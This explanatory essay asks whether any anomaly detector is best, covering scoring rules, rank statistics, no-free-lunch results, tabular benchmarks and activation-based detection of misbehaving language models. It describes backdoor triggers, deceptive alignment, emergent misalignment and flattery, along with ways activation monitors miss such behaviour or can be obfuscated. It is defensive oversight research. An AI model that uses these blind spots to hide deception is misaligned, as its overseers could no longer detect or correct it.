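# Whether any single anomaly detector works best on a language model's internal activations

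## What anomaly detectors measure, and what it means that none is best

Anomaly detection means finding items that do not fit with the rest, such as a forged payment among ordinary ones. An anomaly detector is a rule that gives each data point a score, which is higher when the point looks less like normal data. The user picks a threshold and investigates every point that scores above it. Most of these rules come from statistics and data mining, where the data are usually tables with one row per item. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied them to the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. They hope to detect when a model misbehaves, such as by deceiving its users or acting on a hidden trigger.

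Large comparisons on tabular data have tended to find no single best detector. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), for example, found none of its unsupervised detectors statistically better than the others. Such a result can mean several things, which call for different responses, and whether it carries over to language models depends on which of them a study has found.

### Four ways to score a point

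*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with 502 points on a plane. Four hundred form a loose cluster and a hundred form a tight one. Of the two outliers, one lies far from everything and the other lies just off the edge of the tight cluster. Both fit the paper's definition of an outlier, taken from the statistician Hawkins, as a point that deviates so much that one suspects "a different mechanism" produced it.

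Suppose that points in the loose cluster are about 5 units from their nearest neighbors, and points in the tight cluster about 0.5. Suppose also that the remote outlier is 40 units from the loose cluster and farther from the tight one, and that the near outlier is 3 units from the tight cluster.

The k-nearest-neighbors detector (kNN) scores a point by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where k is a small number that the user chooses. The remote outlier has the highest score, about 40. The near outlier scores about 3, while every point in the loose cluster scores about 5, so any threshold low enough to flag the near outlier also flags four hundred normal points.

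Breunig and colleagues designed the local outlier factor (LOF) for this case. It compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors, in three steps:

- The reachability distance from a point p to a neighbor o is the larger of two numbers: the actual distance between them, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbor. Taking the larger one smooths out chance variation among points that lie very close together.
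- The local density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbors.
- LOF(p) is the average, over those neighbors, of density(o) / density(p).

Deep inside a cluster, tight or loose, the ratio is close to 1. The near outlier has a density of about 1/3 and its neighbors have about 1/0.5, so its LOF is about 6. The remote outlier has an LOF of (1/5) / (1/40), or 8. Both outliers now score well above the normal points.

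Isolation forest separates points with random cuts instead of using distances or densities. The algorithm picks a random feature and a random value of that feature, splits the data there, and keeps splitting each part the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. It builds many trees this way and gives high scores to points that take few cuts to isolate. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) credits the method to Liu, Ting and Zhou and proves that it is effective at finding geometrically isolated points. In the example, the remote outlier is isolated early because most possible cuts fall in the empty space around it. The near outlier takes longer because a random cut rarely lands in a gap 3 units wide.

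Mahalanobis distance is the simplest of the four to compute. It scores a point x by its distance from the mean of the normal data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. The formula is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the normal data. The method treats normal data as one elliptical cloud. With two clusters, the mean falls between them, so the near outlier scores about the same as the hundred normal points beside it, and a point in the empty middle could get the lowest score. When normal data do form one cloud, it needs few other assumptions and has no k to tune.

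### From scores to rankings

The usual measure of a detector on one dataset is AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal point. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal points higher than anomalies. The example has 2 outliers and 500 normal points, which make 1,000 pairs. The kNN score ranks the remote outlier above all 500 normal points but the near outlier above only the 100 in the tight cluster, so 600 pairs are correct and the AUROC is 0.60. LOF's AUROC is close to 1.0.

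Researchers commonly compare detectors over many datasets by their average rank. On each dataset, the best detector gets rank 1, the next best gets rank 2, and so on. Tied detectors each get the mean of the ranks they span. A detector's overall score is the average of its ranks, and lower is better. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) calls this perhaps the most common criterion for comparing several algorithms at once.

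The critical difference diagram, which Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, introduced, sets the average ranks out along a line and joins with a bar any methods whose difference is not statistically significant. In its original form the threshold comes from the Nemenyi test. Two of k methods differ significantly over N datasets if their average ranks are at least

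CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

apart, where k now counts methods and q is a tabulated constant that grows with k. Demšar worked through a case with four variants of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. The average ranks ran from 1.964 to 3.143, a gap of 1.18. The critical difference was 1.25, so the diagram would join all four with one bar. Yet the Friedman test, which checks only whether the methods differ at all, had already rejected the idea that they were equal. At the looser 10% level the threshold fell to 1.12 and two of the variants came out better than the untuned program. About the fourth variant Demšar drew no conclusion, on the ground that the data were insufficient to reach one.

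A bar in such a diagram therefore means that the test found too little evidence of a difference, which is weaker than evidence that the methods are equal. *MARS* (2026) describes the Nemenyi test as conservative and notes that it often misses real differences when there are few datasets. Many later studies, including *ADBench*, instead compare each pair of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and correct for the number of pairs. Changing the test does not change the average ranks, which ignore the size of each win. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a method that loses slightly on 90% of tasks and wins by a wide margin on the other 10%. Many users would prefer this method, but its rival gets a much better average rank.

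### What the detector has to learn from

A ranking of detectors also depends on the data available for fitting. In one of three common settings, the detector gets unlabeled data with some anomalies mixed in. This works only if the anomalies are rare or scattered. When Han and colleagues copied the anomalies in their datasets up to six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by about 16%, because copies of an anomaly are close neighbors of one another.

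In another setting, the detector gets only normal data and scores new points by how far they depart from it. Work on language models mostly uses this setting and calls the normal data "trusted", meaning that the model is known to behave normally on those examples. In the remaining setting, some labeled anomalies are available, so one can train an ordinary classifier. Han and colleagues point out that such a classifier may miss kinds of anomaly that the labels do not cover.

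Some writers use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data only, while *ADBench* mostly uses it for training with a few labeled anomalies. A detector's rank in one of these settings is weak evidence of its rank in another.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it holds a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in a stack reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Activations are the vectors that the network computes at each layer, in the residual stream or elsewhere. Anomaly detectors can be applied to them as to any other numerical data. One can run the model on trusted inputs, save the activations at some layer, fit a Mahalanobis distance or LOF to them, and then score the activations from new inputs.

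A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations with labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. Probes belong to the setting with labeled anomalies, since training them requires examples of the misbehavior in advance. Anomaly detectors are attractive because they can work without such examples. The podcast host Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the aim as detecting bad behavior without having to know exactly what it looks like.

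Anomaly detectors look at activations because a model can produce the same output for different reasons. Paul Christiano based a proposal on this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The model predicts a picture of the diamond on some inputs because the diamond will still be there, and on others because a robber will have swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras. Nobody can tell from the predicted picture which of these will happen.

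The proposed remedy starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond really did stay put, and looks for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in them. Given a new input, one checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. More formally, let f be some numerical property of the model's output and E[f] its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, one estimates how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] follows from the reasons that explain the variation among trusted cases, and how much needs a new reason.

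This method differs from ordinary outlier detection because it looks for an unusual reason for the output, however usual the input looks. Christiano notes that a model may process an innocuous input anomalously and a strange input normally. He adds that the method might also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it calculates that it must, then acts against its developers once deployed. But he recommends first finding out whether the method works on problems like the diamond in the vault.

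Christiano conceded that an adequate definition of "explanation" did not yet exist, and Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, found no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism either. Much of the experimental work has instead treated unusual activations as a sign that the model produced its output for an unusual reason. But a harmless question on a new topic may produce unfamiliar activations, and a bad reason may barely affect them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* adds that methods of this kind are vulnerable to obfuscation, and instead measures how far a set of trusted examples can account for the model's output.

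Christiano also suggested a test that makes such detectors easy to grade. An experimenter trains a model to do a task normally but to respond differently whenever a hidden trigger appears, which is known as a backdoor. The detector then tries to pick out the inputs that trigger the backdoor. Since the experimenter knows which inputs those are, they can compute an AUROC for each detector and, with several such tasks, rank the detectors as they would on tabular data.

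### Tie, reversal and shared failure

The table below gives invented AUROC scores for two detectors, A and B, on three tasks. It has a separate set of scores for each of three situations in which a study might report that no detector is best.

| Situation | Detector | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | A | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
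| Tie | B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| Rank reversal | A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Rank reversal | B | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.67 |
| Shared failure | A | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Shared failure | B | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.67 |

The last two columns are the same in all three situations, so a critical difference diagram would be the same too. It would show no significant difference, because the Nemenyi threshold for two methods and three tasks is 1.13 ranks, and two methods can be at most 1 rank apart. Only the scores on the individual tasks distinguish the situations.

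Two detectors tie when the difference between them is not statistically significant, either because it is too small or because there are too few datasets. If detectors A and B tie by doing about equally well on every task, a practitioner can use whichever takes less compute and lose little performance. If the tie comes from having few datasets, testing on more might still show that one detector is better.

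In a rank reversal, one detector clearly beats another on some tasks and clearly loses on others. Always picking the right detector for the task would raise the mean AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89, so it is worth finding out what sort of anomaly one faces, or running both detectors. In a real case from *ADBench*, LOF was statistically the best unsupervised detector for anomalies that deviate from their immediate neighborhood, but did poorly on anomalies that form their own clusters. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes from such differences that being best on a whole collection of datasets is not by itself evidence of progress on any particular application.

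Shared failure means that all detectors do well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks. It depends on how high the scores are, not on which detector ranks first, so it can occur when detectors tie, as in the table, or when one is slightly ahead everywhere. Picking the better detector for each task would raise the mean AUROC by less than 0.01. Both detectors are close to guessing on Task 2, so the practitioner needs something other than another detector of the same sort, perhaps different features of the model or labeled examples.

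Correlating the two detectors' scores across tasks can distinguish reversal from shared failure. In the table, the correlation is close to −1 for the reversal and close to +1 for the shared failure. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this comparison on real activations. They fitted detectors to the residual stream of two language models on trusted data and tested whether the detectors could flag inputs on which the models had learned to use a faulty rule. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers. On one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over all the methods tried was 0.93 for addition problems and 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text. The paper's summary, that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks", resembles the one from *ADBench*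 but describes shared failure rather than reversal.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Two studies can also find different winners because they made slightly different choices. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, measured how often this happens. They ran seven detectors on datasets drawn from a pool of 690, and varied the choice of datasets, the metric, the random seed and the detectors' hyperparameters (settings such as the k in kNN). Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the resulting benchmarks. The other two were consistently weak, with one coming first in only one of 1,016 benchmarks and the other in none.

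Klüttermann and colleagues measured the instability of the rankings by taking the standard deviation of each detector's rank across benchmark settings and averaging it over the detectors. The result was about 0.34 ranks, which is not small given that the average ranks of all seven detectors lay within 1.51 places of each other. The choice of datasets and hyperparameters accounted for far more of this variation than the choice of metric or seed.

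The choice of methods to compare can also change the result. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared time-series classifiers on 108 datasets. When they replaced one weak classifier with another, two of the remaining classifiers switched places in the ranking and the difference between them became statistically significant, even though neither one's accuracy had changed on any dataset.

An unstable ranking can arise from a tie, where small accidents decide the order, or from a reversal, where the mix of tasks decides it. In the table's reversal case, adding another task just like Task 1 puts A ahead by 0.82 to 0.73 in mean AUROC, while adding one like Task 2 instead puts B ahead by 0.81 to 0.74. Each benchmark would fairly measure its own tasks, but a practitioner whose data resemble Task 2 should ignore the first one. In the shared-failure case, adding a task like Task 2 hardly changes the gap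 between the detectors but lowers both means from about 0.78 to about 0.72, so the choice of tasks affects how good anomaly detection looks more than which detector looks best.

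## Why a detector's rank depends on the anomalies it faces

Detectors can rank differently on different tasks because each way of scoring points suits some anomalies better than others. A result from the 1930s makes this precise and also shows what a user assumes when choosing a detector without having seen any anomalies.

### The best possible score

Suppose normal points follow a distribution with density p and anomalies follow one with density q. A density is high where points are common and low where they are rare. If we knew both densities, the best score for a point x would be the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x).

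To see why, suppose the space is divided into many small cells and a detector chooses which ones to flag. Flagging a cell adds its normal points to the false alarms and its anomalies to the catches. A cell with 1% of the normal points and 10% of the anomalies is a better choice than one with 1% and 3%. So for any limit on false alarms, the detector catches the most anomalies by flagging cells in order of q/p, highest first, until it reaches the limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Because the same order is best for every limit, it also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

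The user of an anomaly detector usually has samples from p, the distribution of normal data, but none from q, the distribution of anomalies. Almost any score is the best one for some q, because multiplying p by an increasing function of the score and normalizing gives a distribution of anomalies that the score detects optimally. Choosing a detector therefore amounts to guessing what q is.

The usual assumption is that anomalies are not concentrated anywhere. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) made this precise in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They measure the density h of the normal data relative to a reference distribution μ, and call a point x anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ. They prove that this rule is the best possible classifier for telling normal points from points drawn from μ, when there are ρ points from μ for each normal point. The reference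 distribution therefore serves as q. They add that many popular methods, including density estimates based on k-nearest neighbors or Gaussian mixtures, implicitly assume that μ is uniform. This assumption is still common in work on images, according to *BAAF* (2026).

If the anomaly density q is uniform, q/p is highest where the normal density p is lowest, so the best detector flags the points with the lowest p. When the normal data form a single Gaussian cloud, Mahalanobis distance ranks points in exactly this order. LOF instead suits anomalies close to the normal data, because its ratio of densities resembles a likelihood ratio in which q is a blurred copy of p.

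Uniformity also depends on the choice of features. The logarithms of incomes spread evenly between $10,000 and $1 million are not themselves evenly spread. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give the points almost any densities, even ones that reverse their order. The change loses no information, yet a detector that flags low-density points would then flag different ones.

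### One set of normal data, two rankings

A small example shows how much a detector's assumptions about anomalies matter. Suppose the normal data are Gaussian with mean (0, 0), and the two axes are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. We can score points by Mahalanobis distance or by plain distance from the mean, which ignores the difference in spread. For a single anomaly, the AUROC is the share of normal points that score lower than the anomaly.

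| Anomaly | Mahalanobis distance | Its AUROC | Plain distance | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.38 |
| (20, 0) | 2 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.95 |

In two dimensions, the share of Gaussian points with a Mahalanobis distance below m is 1 − exp(−m²/2), which is 0.999996 for m = 5 and 0.865 for m = 2. Plain distance depends almost entirely on the first coordinate because the data vary much more along it. About 38% of normal points lie within 5 units of the mean and about 95% within 20.

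Mahalanobis distance beats plain distance by 0.62 AUROC on the first anomaly, (0, 5), and loses to it by 0.09 on the second. In a benchmark that mixed the two, Mahalanobis distance would have the higher mean AUROC as long as more than about one task in eight had an anomaly like (0, 5).

Plain distance would be optimal if, for example, the anomalies followed a Gaussian q with the same mean as the normal data, a standard deviation of 20 along the first axis and about 1.004 along the second. Such anomalies are twice as spread out as normal points in the direction where normal points vary most, and hardly different in the other. Few people would choose that q deliberately, but someone who computes plain distances on unscaled data is in effect assuming something like it. If they first divided the first feature by 10, the normal data would be equally spread in both directions and the two detectors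 would agree on every point.

### What the no-free-lunch argument can settle

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for essentially any score that reduces a data point to a single number, there are anomalies that differ from the normal data but that the detector can identify no better than by guessing. This holds even if the designer knows p, the distribution of normal data, exactly.

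Their proof moves points without changing their scores. In the example, all points on a given ellipse around the mean have the same Mahalanobis distance. Sliding each normal point along its ellipse to the positive half of the long axis produces the anomalies. These all lie on one line, so anyone who knows to look there can easily recognize them. But their Mahalanobis distances have the same distribution as those of normal points, so Mahalanobis distance gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Plain distance from the mean gets about 0.70, because the sliding moved points farther from the mean.

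Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, quantified the trade-off for data that have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and anomalies that shift the data by up to K in one of many perpendicular directions. In each direction, there is a largest amount by which the detection rate can differ from the false alarm rate, α. The squares of these amounts, summed over all the directions, cannot exceed α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

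With 5% false alarms and shifts of one standard deviation, the limit is 0.082. A test aimed at one known direction detects such a shift 26% of the time, and no test can detect shifts even 15% of the time in more than eight directions. At three standard deviations the limit is about 385, high enough to allow near-perfect detection in hundreds of directions. So the choice of detector matters most for faint anomalies, since a single detector might catch nearly all the obvious ones.

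The best-known form of the argument averages over all possible ways to label a set of points, counted as equally likely. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that no classifier does better than guessing on this average. Whether all anomaly detectors tie in the long run depends on what one averages over. A detector's mean AUROC over many kinds of anomaly equals its AUROC against an equal mixture of them. If labels are random, as in the theorem, the mixture looks just like the normal data and every detector gets 0.5. If the mixture instead covers the space evenly, scores that flag low-density points, such as Mahalanobis distance in the example, do best.

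Neither average describes the anomalies people meet in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the practical relevance of such theorems depends on which problems occur in the real world, and that these problems share a good deal of structure. For instance, if kNN does well across many real tables, that would suggest their anomalies have something in common.

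In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a no-free-lunch theorem for detectors that see only normal data, then look for assumptions under which detection becomes possible. Assuming that normal points and anomalies never overlap is not enough, because they may still be arbitrarily close. But if a gap of at least some known width separates them, a detector given enough normal data can learn to tell them apart with as low an error rate as desired. They suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have properties like this. The theorems therefore show that detectors' rankings can reverse, but whether they do on a given family of tasks is an empirical question.

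### Anomalies that do not stand out

In the examples so far, at least one reasonable detector catches the anomaly. This is no longer true if anomalies lie among the normal points, which can happen in two ways.

If anomalies and normal inputs have the same distribution in the feature space (q = p), every score has an AUROC of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove the milder result that any overlap between the two distributions makes perfect detection impossible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two overlapped heavily.

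Li and colleagues also measured how much of the error no detector could remove. They trained a linear classifier on features of both normal and anomalous images, taken from four networks trained on a large collection of photographs. Anomaly detectors are trained without the anomalous images, but even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets of anomalies from normal images. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this one only approximates the best possible detector, but its remaining error suggests that changing the features would help more than changing the scoring rule.

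In the other case, the features distinguish the anomalies, but an outlier score tends to be lower for them than for normal data. If the anomalies in the two-dimensional example have the same mean as the normal data and a tenth of the spread, they lie in the densest part of the normal region, and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.01. Reversing the score would give 0.99, but a user who has seen only normal data has no reason to reverse it.

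More dimensions can make this failure worse. If anomalies are 10% less spread out than normal points in every direction, the Mahalanobis AUROC is 0.45 in 2 dimensions and below 0.001 in 1,000. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) derives general conditions under which this happens when features vary independently. As its title implies, the effect is rare in tabular data.

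This does happen with images. Neural networks trained to estimate the density of pictures of animals and vehicles assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the estimated densities, arguing that the true distribution of animals and vehicles would never produce a house number. On this view, a better model of the normal data would fix the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not guarantee that anomalies are detected, because densities depend on the choice of coordinates. Both could be right, because Zhang and colleagues assume that anomalies lie where normal data never occur, while Le Lan and Dinh consider normal data that can occur anywhere in the space.

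### Reasons to expect a stable ranking on activations

For a language model, p describes the activations on trusted inputs and q describes the activations during misbehavior. A ranking of detectors would be stable if q were similar from one misbehavior to the next.

The best reason to expect this is the linear representation hypothesis. According to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), many features and behaviors are approximately linearly separable in activation space, so a single direction captures each one. Suppose that the trusted activations are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and that a misbehavior shifts them by a fixed vector v without changing their spread. The log-likelihood ratio is then vᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. This is a weighted sum of the activations, which is what a linear probe computes. If several misbehaviors share v, they also share q apart from its strength,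 and a detector sensitive to v should do well on all of them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides some evidence for shared directions. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad advice, such as insecure code, to also misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read identical answers after being told that the speaker was either reckless or careful. In each of four unrelated domains, the differences in activations defined a set of four main directions out of 5,120. The overlap between domains averaged 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Blocking these directions while training the model on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

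*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on a similar idea, that behavior may transfer through the kind of character the model is playing. But Nadaf's results cover one model and one kind of misalignment, and a backdoor can make a model use a faulty rule without changing the character it plays.

Comparing detectors on one layer of one model also avoids a source of ranking reversals found in tabular benchmarks. Each table has its own columns and units, and the worked example showed that rescaling one column can be enough to change a ranking. Activations from the same layer of the same model share one feature space, whatever the task. The feature space differs between layers and between models, so comparisons across them can still produce these reversals.

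If every misbehavior shared one direction v, the ranking of anomaly detectors would be stable, but there would be little reason to use them. A few labeled examples of any one misbehavior would be enough to find v, and a linear probe would outperform every anomaly detector.

### Reasons to expect an unstable one

Misbehaviors may be too different to share a direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both general and specific directions for truth in the same models. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as facts about the world, mostly worked on others, such as logical inferences, but failed almost entirely when the model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so a general direction did exist. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception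 Detection* (2026) also examines whether such directions capture stable concepts or only correlations that hold in a particular context.

Li and colleagues found the same difficulty with anomaly detectors for images. They restricted Mahalanobis distance to the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that worked best against a given set of anomalies, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, the 32 components that helped most with one set made detection clearly worse on two others. If the same is true of a language model's activations, different detectors will work best on different misbehaviors.

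Detectors that flag low densities also get worse at finding anomalies that differ from normal data in only one direction as the number of dimensions grows. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, consider normal data with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions and anomalies shifted by Δ in one of them. They prove that the gap between such a detector's true detection rate and its false alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because the other directions add only noise to the score. For Δ = 5, a large shift, the AUROC falls from 0.999 in 2 dimensions to about 0.87 in 100 and 0.55 in 8,192. A probe along the shifted direction would get 0.9998 in every case.

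Ying and colleagues report that the variation in their activations was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. This helps only some anomaly detectors. Mahalanobis distance weights each of the thousands of directions that barely vary as heavily as one that varies a lot. Plain distance nearly ignores the directions that barely vary, which avoids most of their noise, but it would also miss an anomaly that lay in one of them. As in the two-dimensional example, which detector ranks higher depends on where the misbehavior shows up.

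There are also often fewer trusted examples than dimensions. A thousand examples can vary in at most 999 directions, so in a space of several thousand dimensions their covariance matrix has no inverse and Mahalanobis distance is undefined. For one of their detectors, a likelihood ratio between two fitted Gaussians, Johnston and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the directions in which the trusted data varied. The detector then can't detect an anomaly that lies wholly in the discarded directions. Adding a small constant to every variance instead keeps those directions but gives them heavy weight. Two versions of the same detector can therefore rest on different assumptions about q.

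Finally, misbehavior need not be statistically unusual, and Johnston and colleagues only hypothesize that it is. A model that flatters its users in a tenth of ordinary conversations would probably also do so in some of the trusted data, so its flattery would be part of p.

Deception may also break the usual assumption that anomalies are not concentrated. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers flip more easily than honest ones when one rephrases the question, samples the answer again or adds noise to the activations. The paper's hypothesis is that deception occupies narrower regions of the model's representation space. A narrow region far from the trusted data would still be easy to detect, but Mahalanobis distance, kNN and any other detector that flags low densities would all miss one inside the trusted data.

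## Benchmarks on real tabular datasets

Researchers have run many detectors on many tabular datasets to find out how often the detectors' rankings reverse in practice. Most of these datasets were built for classification. Researchers treat a common class as normal and a rare one as anomalous, withhold the labels while the detectors score the data, and then use the labels to compute each detector's AUROC.

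### Early comparisons

Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, ran 19 detectors on 10 datasets. They recommended kNN for global anomalies, which lie far from all normal data, and LOF for local ones, which are unusual only compared with their neighborhood. When the kind of anomaly is unknown, they suggested HBOS, a fast method that builds a histogram of each feature. They did not test whether the differences between detectors were significant across datasets. The same year, Campos and colleagues compared 12 nearest-neighbor detectors on 11 base datasets and found LOF significantly better than several of the others. Isolation forest later did best in several small comparisons.

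Each team chose its own datasets and procedures, so a new method could rank first because of either choice. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) reviews twelve popular methods and finds that researchers had compared them under inconsistent protocols. The researchers treated different classes as anomalous, split the data differently and chose settings in different ways, which made the results ambiguous.

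### ADBench and its tie

Han and colleagues set out to use one protocol on enough datasets for statistical tests. *ADBench* has 57 datasets, 47 of which earlier researchers had used. Han and colleagues made the other 10 by passing images and texts through pretrained neural networks and keeping the networks' internal features. They left out datasets with 40% or more anomalies.

The researchers trained 14 unsupervised detectors on a random 70% of each dataset's rows, including unlabeled anomalies, and used them to score the remaining 30%. They ran every detector with its default settings and averaged the results over three runs. Other parts of the study used injected anomalies and detectors that learn from labels.

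Fourteen detectors make 91 pairs. To allow for so many comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/91, or about 0.0005, before any difference counts as significant. None of the unsupervised detectors was statistically better than all the others, though there could still be a group of good detectors and a group of bad ones. Bars in the critical difference diagram join most of the detectors, and Han and colleagues remark that two neural-network methods, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did surprisingly badly against much simpler ones.

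### A leading group and two kinds of dataset

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, found such a division. They collected 52 tables and dropped two on which nearly every detector had an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6. On the other 50 they ran 33 detectors, each with a range of sensible settings. They averaged each detector's AUROC over its settings because a user without labels can't tell which setting is best.

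The study compared 33 detectors on 50 datasets using the Nemenyi test, which at that size treats two detectors as significantly different only if their average ranks differ by about seven places. The extended isolation forest (EIF), which makes slanted cuts instead of cutting along one feature at a time, significantly outperformed 14 other detectors, with a mean AUROC of 0.770. A robust form of Mahalanobis distance scored 0.762. It estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data so that anomalies distort them less. The ordinary isolation forest scored 0.759.

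EIF beat 14 detectors, including LOF and most of the neural networks designed for images, and did not differ significantly from the remaining 18. On a typical dataset, many of the detectors reached about 90% of the best detector's AUROC.

Bouman and colleagues then grouped the datasets by which detectors did well on them, and found two clusters. LOF and its relatives were among the better detectors on the 17 datasets in the first cluster, which the researchers called local. They called the second cluster, of 32 datasets, global. One dataset fitted neither. The table gives the mean AUROC of five detectors.

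| Detector | All 50 datasets | 17 local | 32 global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| kNN, distance to the k-th neighbor | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.770 |
| kNN, mean distance to k neighbors | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.700 | 0.513 | 0.807 |
| LOF | 0.617 | 0.695 | 0.580 |

For real anomalies, PCA, which looks for unusual values along the main directions of variation, beats LOF by 0.23 on the global datasets but loses to it by 0.18 on the local ones. LOF's poor overall average comes from a collection with almost twice as many global datasets as local ones.

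The reversal matters less for someone choosing between the leading detectors. Using mean-distance kNN on the local datasets and EIF on the global ones would average 0.81 over the 49 datasets, compared with 0.78 for EIF alone, but it requires knowing which group a dataset belongs to. The two detectors did not differ significantly in either group under the Nemenyi test. Bouman and colleagues recommend keeping both and suggest that these two are enough for tables like theirs.

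The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers formed the groups from the same scores they then compared within each group. Two datasets offer a partial check. Goldstein and Uchida had derived both from the same handwritten digits, choosing different classes so that the anomalies were local in one and global in the other. Each dataset fell into the expected group. On the local version, LOF scored 0.98 and PCA 0.34, while on the global version, LOF scored 0.72 and PCA 0.78. Mean-distance kNN scored 0.98 on both.

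### One study, two winners

The preprint of this study, which Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) posted under the same title, compared 32 detectors on the 52 datasets left after exclusions. A different detector performed best, the version of kNN that uses the distance to the k-th neighbor, and it significantly outperformed 14 others. The datasets again split into a local and a global group, but the local group contained only 12 datasets. LOF averaged 0.71 on the local group and 0.60 on the global group. The recommended toolbox contained three detectors.

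Between the preprint and the published study, the researchers added a detector, changed some settings, removed three datasets and stopped deleting duplicate rows. Keeping duplicates can matter a lot. For example, a dataset of network connections called http has 567,498 rows, of which 2,211 are attacks. Only 72 of those attacks are distinct, so each one occurs about 30 times on average. The study used the distance to the k-th neighbor, with k from 5 to 29. When duplicates are kept, this distance is zero for many attacks because their identical copies fill the whole neighborhood.

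In the published version, both forms of kNN have an AUROC of 0.15 on the http dataset, far worse than guessing, while EIF scores 0.99. A fall from near 1.0 to 0.15 on one of 50 datasets would lower a detector's mean by about 0.017. Between the versions, the mean AUROC of k-th-neighbor kNN fell by 0.024, from 0.769 to 0.745, while EIF's mean hardly changed.

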